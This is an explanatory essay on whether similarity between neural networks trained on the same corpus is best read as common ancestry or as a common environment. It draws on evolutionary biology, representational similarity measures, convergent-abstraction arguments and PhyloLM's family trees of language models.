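# Shared training data as common ancestry or common environment in comparisons of neural networks

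## Homology, convergence and two networks trained on the same text

Evolutionary biologists mainly explain a resemblance between two species either as homology, where both inherited the trait from a common ancestor, or as convergence, where each acquired it separately, usually because both faced similar demands. Researchers who compare artificial neural networks have borrowed these terms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights using a corpus, which is a body of text, images or other data. Networks trained on the same corpus tend to end up alike, and it is not obvious which of the two explanations fits.

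Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied fifty language models in *PolyPythias*. The models come in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size. Every run used the same collection of English documents, about 300 billion tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The runs differed in their random seed, a number that determined the network's starting weights and how the documents were shuffled into batches. The team tested how well a simple classifier could identify linguistic properties of a word, such as its part of speech or whether it names a person, from each network's internal encoding of it. The results hardly depended on the seed. But when the networks answered multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and two of the 410-million-weight runs became unstable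 during training.

Nobody copied weights between these networks, so their similarity looks like convergence. But they learned almost everything they encode about English from the same 300 billion tokens, which looks more like inheritance.

### The biological terms

Homology is a similarity between species that inherited the trait from a common ancestor. The textbook example is the vertebrate forelimb. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper do different jobs, but all contain a humerus, a radius and an ulna, as do fossils of lobe-finned fish. The anatomist Richard Owen introduced the word to biology in 1843 to mean the same organ in different animals, whatever its form or function. In 1859, Darwin explained such similarities by common ancestry.

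Convergent evolution produces similar traits separately in different lineages, and biologists call such traits analogous. Sharks are fish, ichthyosaurs were reptiles and dolphins are mammals, but all three evolved much the same streamlined body from distant ancestors that lacked it. Jan Kulveit uses this example in an essay about AI systems and gives the usual explanation, that each animal needed to swim fast and use energy efficiently under the same laws of hydrodynamics.

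Homoplasy, a term Ray Lankester coined in 1870, is any similarity that common ancestry does not explain. It includes convergence and parallel evolution. In parallel evolution, lineages separately evolve a similar trait using the same inherited developmental mechanisms. Homoplasy also includes independent losses, as when snakes and several groups of legless lizards each lost their limbs, and coincidences, which are common in DNA because the genetic code is redundant and mutations accumulate at random.

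The same pair of organs can be homologous under one description and analogous under another. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, since the last common ancestor of birds and bats had forelimbs. They are analogous as wings, since that ancestor could not fly, and bird wings have feathers on the forearm while bat wings have skin stretched over long fingers. So anyone who calls a similarity homologous has to say under which description.

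Biologists distinguish convergence from homology because convergence is evidence about the problem a trait solves. If several lineages independently evolve a streamlined body, there are probably few good shapes for a fast swimmer. If thousands of species share a limb skeleton because they inherited it from one ancestor, that skeleton evolved only once, and the comparison doesn't rule out that another skeleton would have worked as well for that ancestor.

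Convergence has become central to an old argument about whether evolution would repeat itself if life started over. Stephen Jay Gould thought it would not, because chance events send lineages down different paths. Simon Conway Morris thought it would. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, his reason is that life on earth has a finite set of niches, and the problems they pose have a finite number of engineering solutions. Klimentidis (2012), in *On the Limits of Diversity*, draws a similar lesson from George McGhee's book on convergence. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, cites a survey of known gene variants that found similar traits had often evolved in distinct groups through independent mutations in the same genes, and asks whether this means that the range of possibilities is limited.

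The inference does not always hold. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* notes that similar traits can also arise independently by chance. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* adds that similar traits may have different genetic causes and that the links between genetic change, similarity and selection are still unclear.

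### How training sets the weights

Before training, a network has only its starting weights, which a random number generator usually picks from a seed. A language model in this state produces noise. Training then repeats one cycle many times over:

1. The training program takes a batch of text from the corpus.
2. At each position in the text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next.
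3. A loss function scores those probabilities against the token that actually came next. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6.
4. The program works out, for each weight $w$, which way a small change would reduce the average loss $L$ on that batch, and moves the weight slightly in that direction.

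In its simplest form the correction in step 4 is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Each of the runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared went through 143,000 of these corrections, with slightly over two million tokens in each batch.

Engineers choose the architecture (the layout of the computation), the loss and the tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens), and the seed supplies random numbers. The rest comes from the corpus, a little at each step of this cycle, and no step gives the network a dictionary or a grammar.

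### How researchers compare two networks

A network processes an input in successive layers. Each layer encodes the input as a list of numbers, called the network's representation of the input at that layer. Two networks' lists do not match up entry by entry, because the fifth number in one need not play the same role as the fifth number in the other, and the lists may differ in length.

Researchers can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist John Rupert Firth, who held that you know a word by the company it keeps. Lee, Weber and colleagues found in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) that the nearest neighbours of "police" in one version of the language model GPT-2 include "cops", "Officers", "NYPD" and "LAPD". If a second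 network puts the same words around "police", the two networks match on that word, even if their underlying numbers differ. Representational alignment is the degree to which networks match in this way over a whole set of inputs.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score turns this into a number. For each input $i$, take the $k$ inputs closest to it in network A, call that set $S_A(i)$, and do the same for network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

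$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}.$$

In a made-up example with five words and $k = 2$, network B places "cat" somewhat closer to the vehicles than network A does.

| Word | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| dog | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 2 of 2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| car | bus, wolf | bus, cat | 1 of 2 |
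| bus | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 of 2 |

The networks share 7 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.7. That is only 0.2 above the chance level of 0.5, because each word has four possible neighbours and two random picks of two would overlap by half on average. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ items. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models using ten neighbours and 1,000 images. The chance level there is only about 0.01, so a score much lower than 0.7 can be stronger evidence that two networks are similar.

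Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs instead of only the close ones. It takes each network's table of similarities between inputs, subtracts the averages, and measures how close the two tables are to being proportional, with 1 for a perfect match. Huh and colleagues preferred the neighbour score for their purposes, partly because CKA also depends on how similar a network's representations of two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

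In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 common words. The internal representations of models from different families scored about 0.76 on a version of CKA corrected so that unrelated representations average zero.

The choice of similarity measure matters even for networks that differ only in their seed. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares pairs of such BERT language models. By CKA, a middle layer of one network was closer to the matching layer of the other than to layers three steps away in its own network. By PWCCA, another common measure, a change of seed could make representations differ more than even a large change in depth did.

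The effect of a shared corpus is clearer in word embeddings, which are older, simpler models that assign each word a single fixed vector. *RPD* (2020) proposes a distance between two sets of these vectors and applies it to two standard training methods, skip-gram and GloVe. For both, changing the text changed the vectors far more than changing the random seed did. With skip-gram, retraining on the same text from a new seed moved the vectors by 0.027 on average, while training on a different text moved them by 0.12 to 0.18. With GloVe the gap was wider, 0.059 against roughly 0.7.

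The platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. On this view, text and images are projections of the same world, and larger networks trained on more varied tasks recover more of that world.

The paper describes "selective pressures" toward this shared representation. It treats agreement among separate networks as evidence of a constraint outside them, much as the biologists do with dolphins. A shared corpus complicates this inference. Quanta Magazine explains that stronger models trained on the same data might grow more alike only because they have become better at picking up that dataset's quirks.

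### Where the analogy leaves a gap

An organism gets its genes from its parents and its living conditions from its surroundings, and a biologist can vary one without the other, for example by moving fish from a stream to a lake. The distinction between homology and convergence relies on this separation. Among the dolphin's ancestors, animals with worse fins had a harder time surviving in the sea, but the sea did not create the differences between their fins.

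The corpus acts as both environment and ancestor for a network. It sets the demands, because the loss measures how badly the network predicts that particular text. It also supplies the content, such as the frequent appearance of "police" near "officers". The starting weights are a poor counterpart to a genome because they are random numbers and hold almost no information about English.

This is easiest to see in a language model's embedding table, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In most language models, a batch corrects a token's vector only if the token appears in that batch, as Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) note in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. They followed two large models through training using 339 saved snapshots. Within about 10,000 steps, distances between word vectors agreed with human judgments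 of word similarity almost as well as they would at the end of training. The vectors of the most frequent words lost all trace of their random starting positions, while those of rarer words kept some.

Lee and colleagues found a few tokens whose neighbourhoods had nothing in common between models, which may be the extreme case. They suggest that these tokens are in the vocabulary but were missing from the training text, so their vectors are probably still the random ones assigned before training. If that is right, the models represent a word similarly only when the training text contains it.

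Some networks have a common ancestor in the ordinary sense, and the similarities they inherit from it can reasonably be called homology. Developers often train a finished model further to follow instructions, so the new model begins with the old one's weights. When Lee and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with their instruction-trained versions, the correlation between each pair's tables of token similarities was close to 1.

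Similarity between networks that were started separately but trained on the same corpus is hard to classify. The corpus can be treated as common ancestry, inherited material that produces something like homology, or as a common environment to which each network adapts separately, which produces something like convergent evolution. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explicitly takes the environment view, stating that different models come to represent numbers alike because they share the constraints of training data and tokenization.

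Other uses of the vocabulary are looser. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, a researcher who studies the internal workings of networks, compares features that recur across networks to similar anatomies across animals. He attributes the anatomical similarities simply to "evolution", which could mean either homology or convergence. Many of the best-known similarities in animal anatomy are homologies, but the features Olah describes recur even when the networks' datasets and architectures differ, which sounds more like convergence. Biologists also have categories for intermediate cases, including parallel evolution and collateral evolution, in which separate lineages draw on the same older gene variants.

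## The case for treating shared data as a common environment

Two *PolyPythias* runs of the same size shared no weights at any point. The training text affected each network's weights only through the gradient (the direction in which small changes to the weights would alter the loss fastest), which was computed from each batch. Whatever the two networks have in common at the end of training therefore developed separately in each while both were trained to predict the same text, and this fits the definition of convergent evolution.

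Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, make a similar argument about language models and people. In one of their examples, Dutch speakers shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they don't shorten "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is") to "ik weet wat das". The rule depends on sentence structure. Parents don't teach it, and nobody programs it into a language model. But a network that predicts the contraction in the wrong place is slightly less accurate on Dutch text, so training adjusts its weights to make that prediction less likely. On this account, people and models reach the same rule by different processes. If so, two models should converge even more easily, since they are trained on the same text with much the same loss.

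The evidence for this example is thin. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro report one informal session in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two sentences apart and explained why. That model may also have trained on linguists' discussions of the rule. The two authors propose a harder test, using constructions that almost never occur in any corpus but about which native speakers still have clear intuitions.

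### Training as a form of selection

Some researchers who study the insides of networks already think in evolutionary terms. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. The researcher Naomi Saphra, quoted in Quanta Magazine (2025), adapts his line to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the training cycle described earlier.

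The comparison can be set out term by term. Much of this table follows van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro.

| Evolution | Training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The successive weight settings of one run, each a slightly changed copy of the last | A run has no branches and no competing siblings |
| Variation | Random starting weights, then a small change at every correction | Mutations are undirected, while a gradient points toward improvement |
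| Environment | The corpus, as the loss measures it | The corpus stays fixed, while organisms alter their surroundings |
| Selection | Changes that lower the loss accumulate | No network dies or reproduces |
| Trait | A representation at some layer | Researchers must choose a similarity measure before they can say that two networks share it |

The difference in how variation arises looks serious. A mutation is a blind change that selection then keeps or discards, while gradient descent calculates which way to go. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show that this matters less than it seems. They consider a procedure that uses no gradients:

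1. Add a small random number, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to every weight.
2. Compute the change in loss, $\Delta U$.
3. Keep the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{-\beta \Delta U})$, and otherwise go back to the old ones. A larger $\beta$ means stricter selection.

Changes that lower the loss always survive, and changes that raise it sometimes fail. For small mutations, the average movement of a weight $x_i$ per step is

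$$-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i},$$

which is gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Random noise comes on top of this.

Suppose that the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in a single weight, that each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01, and that $\beta = 10$. Out of 1,000 mutations, about 500 move the weight down, and all of these survive. Of the 500 that move it up, about 452 survive, because $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$. The weight therefore moves down by a net 48 steps, or 0.48, compared with the 0.5 that the formula predicts.

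I take this to be one of the better arguments for the environment reading.

A random number generator generates every candidate change in the mutation procedure, and the corpus affects only which changes survive, as the sea affects which fins survive. If ordinary training behaves like a smoothed version of that procedure, the corpus has a similar role in both.

The equivalence is exact only as mutations become vanishingly small, although Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations with finite mutations. A gradient also carries far more information per step, because it supplies a number for every weight, while keeping or rejecting a mutation conveys at most one bit about the corpus.

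The procedure also works on a single network, so selection of this kind doesn't need a population. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, reaches a similar conclusion from the biological side. He writes natural selection and gradient descent in one form:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the traits or weights, $f$ for the slope of performance with respect to them, $b$ for influences such as momentum, and $\xi$ for noise. The matrix $M$ rescales the response to the slope. In natural selection, $\theta$ is the population average of the traits and $M$ is their covariance matrix. As the population clusters more tightly around that average, the equation becomes an update to a single set of values.

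Frank describes the law as a way of partitioning change that contains no empirical hypothesis, so it isn't evidence that training and evolution produce similar results. It does help identify one difference between them, which is their dependence on existing variation. A population can't respond to selection on a trait that doesn't vary within it, so its ancestry limits how it can evolve next. Plain gradient descent applies the same step size to every weight and needs no existing variants.

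Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. They are disputing a prediction that AI systems will evolve selfish drives, but the point applies here too. Shared data can count as a common environment even if training isn't fully Darwinian, as long as the networks have separate origins and face a shared demand. Two runs from different seeds meet both conditions.

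### Three pressures toward one solution

A shared demand produces similar networks only if it has few good solutions. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to think so, which they present as "selective pressures". They start from the usual objective of training:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{dataset}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f, x)\right] + \mathcal{R}(f).$$

The function class $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function that the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ scores a function $f$ on an example $x$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that score over the dataset. The regularisation term $\mathcal{R}$ adds a penalty, for instance on large weights. Training searches for the function $f^*$ with the lowest sum of average loss and penalty.

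The multitask scaling hypothesis concerns the dataset and the loss. Each example and task constrains the representation, and fewer representations satisfy many constraints than satisfy a few. Suppose that 1,000 representations are possible and each new task rules out half of those left. One task would leave 500, and nine would leave about two. Real tasks overlap, so each may rule out much less than half. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as many tasks at once, which would make the constraints on language models unusually strong.

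The capacity hypothesis is that if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to compute it, even when their architectures differ. A small network's function class may not include it, and two small networks may learn different approximations.

Two large networks could still give the same answers on the training data and represent it differently inside. If the simplicity bias hypothesis is right, this is less likely for larger networks. Deep networks tend toward simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that the tendency grows with size. Part of the tendency can come from the regularisation term, but it also appears in networks trained without one.

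The multitask pressure comes from the corpus, but capacity and simplicity bias are properties of the networks. A shared environment therefore explains similar representations only if the networks are also similar. A biologist might call some of the similarity between representations parallel evolution.

Huh and colleagues also grouped their 78 vision models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks. The models that did well resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied more. The environment reading predicts this, just as it predicts that animals well adapted to swimming should look more alike than poorly adapted ones. But the models also differed in architecture, objective and dataset, so the comparison can't show that competence caused the similarity. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes later work by EPFL researchers, who question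 what such similarity scores mean.

The argument also implies that convergence should fail between systems built for different narrow tasks. Huh and colleagues note that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may share very little.

Comparisons with brains are the clearest case of separate origins, because a brain and a network share neither weights nor building materials. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares 630 language and vision models with brain scans of four people looking at natural images, and describes the resemblance as convergent evolution. Even here the separation is incomplete, because people wrote the text and took the photographs that such models train on.

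### The Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis

The fullest statement of the environment reading is Kulveit's May 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. It proposes that learning systems often arrive at the same abstractions for the same reason that sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. By abstraction, Kulveit means a compressed description. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about $10^{25}$ numbers, but for most purposes a few are enough, such as its position and momentum. Computation uses resources in every physical system, so Kulveit expects pressure toward good compression almost everywhere.

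He expects convergence when learners have similar data, similar pressures and similar tasks, and when the range of workable solutions is limited. The shared environment has several layers:

- **Physics.** Every learner in this universe meets objects that persist, causes that precede effects, and space with the same structure.
- **Scale.** Human concepts centre on things that measure about a metre, last about a second and weigh about a kilogram.
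- **Sensors.** A learner that relies on vision will form different abstractions from one that relies on sonar or smell.
- **Human language and culture.** Systems that learn from human data share this layer as well.

Kulveit imagines aliens landing on Earth. He would expect them to already know arithmetic and geometry, but to have concepts such as chairs, money and promises only if they had studied Earth or trained on human data.

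Two language models trained on the same corpus share all of these layers, as far as the text conveys them. If both represent numbers in similar ways, the cause could be arithmetic itself or the way English writers use numerals, and we can't tell which from the similarity alone. The earlier study of number representations attributes the environmental pressure to the data and the tokenizer, which are much closer to the human end of the list.

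### What convergence depends on

*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) describes biological convergence in terms of basins and attractors. Lineages that enter a basin tend to move toward its attractor. For sharks and dolphins, the basin is hunting fish in water, and the attractor is a streamlined body.

Whether a lineage enters the basin depends on its earlier history, which they discuss as contingency. The shark-like body, for example, depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same sea and look nothing like sharks. So the same environment can produce different results in lineages that start with different traits.

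Kulveit and Hadshar also warn against simply counting the cases that share a trait. They attribute the hooves of many animals to homology, so they take the number of hoofed species as evidence only that hooves do no great harm. Likewise, a hundred models fine-tuned from one set of finished weights may all share a feature, but they count as only one origin. Ten runs from ten seeds count as ten origins if their shared data is treated as a common environment.

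*Contingency*, a follow-up essay, makes the dependence more precise with the example of trees. Trees evolved many times, but always among vascular plants, which have tissue for carrying water and evolved once, about 420 to 430 million years ago. Trees are therefore convergent within vascular plants but contingent on vascular plants existing. The essay adds that the line between a system's ancestors and its environment would probably be much messier for technology than for organisms. This concession matters because the environment reading relies on drawing that line.

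Kulveit's main example of contingency in machine learning is image classifiers. On ordinary photographs, their abstraction of an apple largely matches people's. But someone who deliberately searches for small changes to the pixels can make a classifier confidently report a toaster where people still see an apple.

He then describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. When a picture of a cloud was altered so that the classifier would see a mountain, it gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow. An elephant altered to look like a dinosaur turned green and grew spikes. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on images from the internet converge on human-like visual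 abstractions, but only if they have some constraint of this kind.

The example shows that shared data has limits as an explanation, because changing how the network processed its images changed how closely it matched people. It also shows a weakness in similarity scores. Researchers usually compute them on ordinary inputs, where two networks may agree for different reasons.

### Does convergence point to the world?

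Kulveit contrasts his view with John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises the hypothesis as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on some compact summaries that are useful for prediction. The standard example is temperature, which sums up the motion of many gas molecules.

Kulveit separates two ideas about natural abstractions, that the world supports compact summaries that work in many contexts and that many learners converge on them. He accepts the convergence but treats it as a fact about learners under similar pressures, which may or may not reflect the structure of the world. He thinks this weaker claim explains most of the evidence for natural abstractions and for the platonic representation hypothesis.

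Several readers doubted that the two claims are distinct. One argued that the important pressures, to predict well and to use resources efficiently, are nearly universal, so whatever learners converge on under them would also be a feature of the world. Another reply to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* drew a comparison with wings, which evolved repeatedly because physical laws limit how anything can fly. It argued that the convergence and the laws are therefore parts of the same phenomenon.

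This reply works well for wings, because they all operate in the same air, but less well for a corpus. Predicting the same text pushes two networks to learn its writers' habits, its formatting and its mistakes as well. Their convergence still points to a constraint outside the networks, but that constraint may be specific to those documents.

Another exchange was about what makes things similar. Two colours can be close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue, but further apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One reader argued that natural abstractions therefore need a privileged way of describing things, while convergent ones need only learners that happen to describe things alike. A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory makes this choice unnecessary. The reader doubted that anyone had established such an objective standard.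 The defender gave the example of a smooth, reversible transformation that distorts a set of points drawn from two overlapping sources. The visible clusters disappear, but the data still contain enough information to recover the distinction between the sources. The reader asked whether the same concept would survive in a different space, and the defender replied that it would under most transformations.

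### An environment that contains answers

The hardest objection to treating shared data as an environment is that a corpus contains worked answers, whereas an ordinary environment only poses problems. In the sea, slow swimmers go hungry, but the sea contains no design for a fin. A corpus of English contains grammatical sentences, correct sums and explanations of why the sky is blue, written by people who had already solved the problems involved. Training scores every prediction against what one of those people wrote.

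Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro acknowledge the difference. In their account, the environment is the output of human thought, and a language model has to survive in a world that already consists of language. One reader of Kulveit's essay made the related point that learners, often human ones, generate the datasets that other learners learn from.

James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, made the stronger claim that models trained on the same dataset for long enough converge to nearly the same point, whatever their architecture, because they are approximating the dataset (quoted in Willison 2024). If he is right, two similar models may be more like two copies of one original than like a shark and a dolphin, which evolved similar body shapes separately.

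A defender of the environment reading can reply that the corpus contains the text a network learns to predict, but no weights. Dutch text shows where writers contract "dat is", but each network still has to develop an internal way to predict this. The reply is weaker where a representation mostly mirrors the text. For example, "police" often appears near "officers" in the corpus, so a network that places the two words close together may have done little more than record that pattern.

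## The case for treating shared data as common ancestry

A language model resembles its corpus, as offspring resemble their parents. Training pushes it to produce what people wrote, so it ends up with their grammar, their idioms and many of their mistakes. An environment can shape organisms without this resemblance, as the sea did when it favoured certain body shapes in sharks. On the ancestry reading, two models are alike because both copy the same source, much as siblings are alike because they have the same parents.

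The loss function makes this precise. For a given context, let $p(t)$ be the share of cases in which token $t$ comes next in the corpus, and let $q(t)$ be the probability that the network gives it. The average loss is

$$-\sum_t p(t)\log q(t) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the text. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's probabilities are from the text's frequencies, and is zero only when the two are equal. If "salt and" continues with "pepper" 70% of the time and with "vinegar" 20% of the time, a network gets the lowest loss by predicting exactly those proportions. A second network trained on the same text has the same target. If each network is within 0.05 of the text's frequencies (measured by the largest gap in probability for any set of tokens), the two networks can't be more than 0.10 apart.

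Shared mistakes strengthen the case for treating shared data as common ancestry. Editors of ancient texts use shared copying errors to work out which manuscripts have a common source, because two scribes would rarely make the same odd slip independently. Similarly, if two models repeat the same false quotation, both most likely learned it from text containing it, since nothing about the world outside the corpus would lead them to produce it.

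### Leaf insects and songbirds

Resemblance to a source doesn't establish descent from it. *A tree of leaves* describes insects that avoid being eaten because predators mistake them for parts of plants. This disguise, called masquerade, evolved repeatedly, including in butterflies, grasshoppers and mantises. Most species in the order of stick and leaf insects look like twigs. Leaf mimicry in that order is almost exclusive to one family of just over 100 species, according to *Chromosome-level genome assembly and transcriptomes of the leaf insect Cryptophyllium westwoodii*. The dead-leaf butterfly belongs to a different order, and its wings have the shape, colour and veins of a withered leaf.

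Insects and plants share a distant ancestor, but it had no leaves. Predators act roughly like a loss function because they eat the insects they notice and spare the ones that look most like a leaf. A leaf insect and a dead-leaf butterfly resemble each other because both match the same original, a leaf. Biologists call this convergence, and two language models could be alike in the same way.

Nor does descent require close resemblance, since a human arm and a whale's flipper are homologous.

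Birdsong better supports the ancestry reading. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* describes how a young songbird memorises the song of a tutor, commonly its father, and later adjusts its own voice until it matches the memory. White-crowned sparrows hear the song in spring and start singing in the autumn. A bird that is isolated between the two seasons still develops a normal song, but one that goes deaf in that period doesn't, because it can't hear its own errors. In *Statistical learning in songbirds*, Fehér, Ljubičić and colleagues (2017) describe this as matching vocal production to the statistics of the sensory input, which would also be a fair description of training a language model.

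Biologists nevertheless speak of song inheritance, and they run experiments to separate it from genetic inheritance. Lewis, Soma and colleagues (2021), in *Like Father Like Son*, analysed 676 songs from 73 Java sparrows, some of which had grown up with foster parents. *Statistical learning for vocal sequence acquisition in a songbird* describes an experiment even closer to learning from a corpus. The researchers housed five young Bengalese finches separately and played each recordings of one unrelated male, seven times every morning and seven times every afternoon. They then compared the birds' adult songs with the recordings.

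Learned songs also have histories. *Evidence for cumulative cultural evolution in bird song* describes how changes accumulate as birds learn from one another, until separate populations sing different dialects. Conservationists try to save such traditions. Only two males in a zoo population of regent honeyeaters, both from the wild, sang the typical song of the Blue Mountains in Australia. After the tutoring programme described in *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, 32 males sang it, which was 42% of the males in the zoo population.

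A learner can inherit a trait by correcting its own errors. A tutor, for example, affects a pupil's voice only through the mismatch the pupil hears between their voices. This weakens the argument that a corpus must be an environment because it affects the weights only through gradients.

But a tutor passes on only the song, and each bird has to develop its own brain circuits for singing it. Two pupils of one tutor therefore have culturally homologous songs, but they didn't inherit their circuits from the tutor. By analogy, language models' shared habits of writing would descend from the corpus, but it wouldn't follow that their internal representations do. Whether a similarity counts as homology depends on which trait is being compared, as it does with the wings of birds and bats.

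### Does the source have to be a learner?

A tutor bird learned its song from an older bird, and its pupil can teach the song to a younger one, so each copy can serve as the original for the next. A leaf, by contrast, doesn't get its shape by imitating anything, and no plant copies the false veins on a butterfly's wing. This suggests a better criterion than resemblance, which is whether an earlier learner produced what the later learner copies.

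Most text meets this criterion, because its writers learned their language from other people and models learn from what those writers wrote. Photographs meet it only partly, because a photographer chooses the subject and the framing, but the shape of a mountain doesn't depend on any learner. Sensor readings hardly meet it. The case for common ancestry is therefore stronger for two language models than for two vision models.

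The criterion also covers correct answers. Arithmetic explains why textbooks agree that seven times eight is 56, but a network that learns this from textbooks still gets it from earlier learners. Similarly, a dolphin's streamlined body helps it swim, but it is still homologous with the body of another dolphin species that inherited it from the same ancestor.

In some cases the earlier learner is itself a model. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats a chain of such models as a population with inheritance. Knowledge in this theory is a set of items, each with a probability, and an item can be a fact, a capability or a way of behaving. One generation has three steps:

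1. Draw $n$ samples from the parent's output.
2. Optionally add $m$ samples of verified real data.
3. Fit the child to the combined samples.

Without real data, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift (random change in how common each gene variant is). Diversity $H$ is the chance that two random draws give different items. It shrinks on average as

$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

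With 200 samples per generation, about 61% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations. Including real data in each generation stops the decline. When $m$ samples per generation are real and they are a small minority, diversity settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the level in the real data. This is two thirds for one real sample per generation and 95% for ten, however many samples come from the parent.

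Gilestro compares real data to immigration. Immigrants bring gene variants with them, so in this scheme real data counts as inherited material, even when it comes directly from the world rather than from another learner. Selection corresponds to a separate verifier that scores the models. This separation helps show what is odd about ordinary pretraining (the initial training on a large corpus), where the same text supplies the material and is used to score the result.

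Trained networks only roughly follow the theory. An image generator trained on its own output went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, but it kept all thirty when about 10% of its training data was real. Two sequence generators lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts because they assigned some probability to items they had never seen. These results are about what networks generate, so they support inheritance of outputs more than inheritance of internal representations.

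### PhyloLM

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies the ancestry reading most directly, by drawing family trees of language models. It starts from the observation that developers rarely build a new model from scratch. The paper argues that most new models inherit features from existing ones, "such as training data or initial weights", so data and weights both count as inherited features. The method then borrows a measure of genetic distance between populations.

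| Population genetics | PhyloLM |
|---|---|
| Population | A language model |
| Gene | A prompt, the text that the model has to continue |
| Allele (one variant of a gene) | The token that the model produces next |

In a population, some individuals carry one allele and some another. A language model likewise continues the same prompt with different tokens if someone samples from it repeatedly. Let $P_1(a|g)$ be the share of samples in which model 1 continues prompt $g$ with token $a$. The similarity of two models is

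$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a|g)^2\right)}},$$

and the distance between them is $D = -\log S$. Identical models have a similarity of 1, and models that never produce the same token have a similarity of 0.

Here is a made-up example with two prompts.

| Prompt | Token | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
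| "She drank some" | tea | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| | coffee | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "The sky was" | blue | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | grey | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The numerator is $0.48 + 0.08 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 1.06$. The squared probabilities sum to 1.18 for model 1 and 1.34 for model 2, and the square root of their product is about 1.257. The similarity is therefore about 0.84 and the distance about 0.17.

Yax and colleagues took 128 prompts from collections of mathematical text and programming problems, and used 32 samples for each. They wanted prompts on which models differ somewhat. "May the force be with" would be useless, since every model continues it with "you". For models with different tokenizers, they compared the first four characters of the output. They then used neighbour joining, an algorithm common in genetics, to turn the table of distances between models into a tree.

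Developers had disclosed which model came from which in part of the Mistral family. Given five models at the ends of the known branches, the method recovered the correct tree. With programming prompts, however, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

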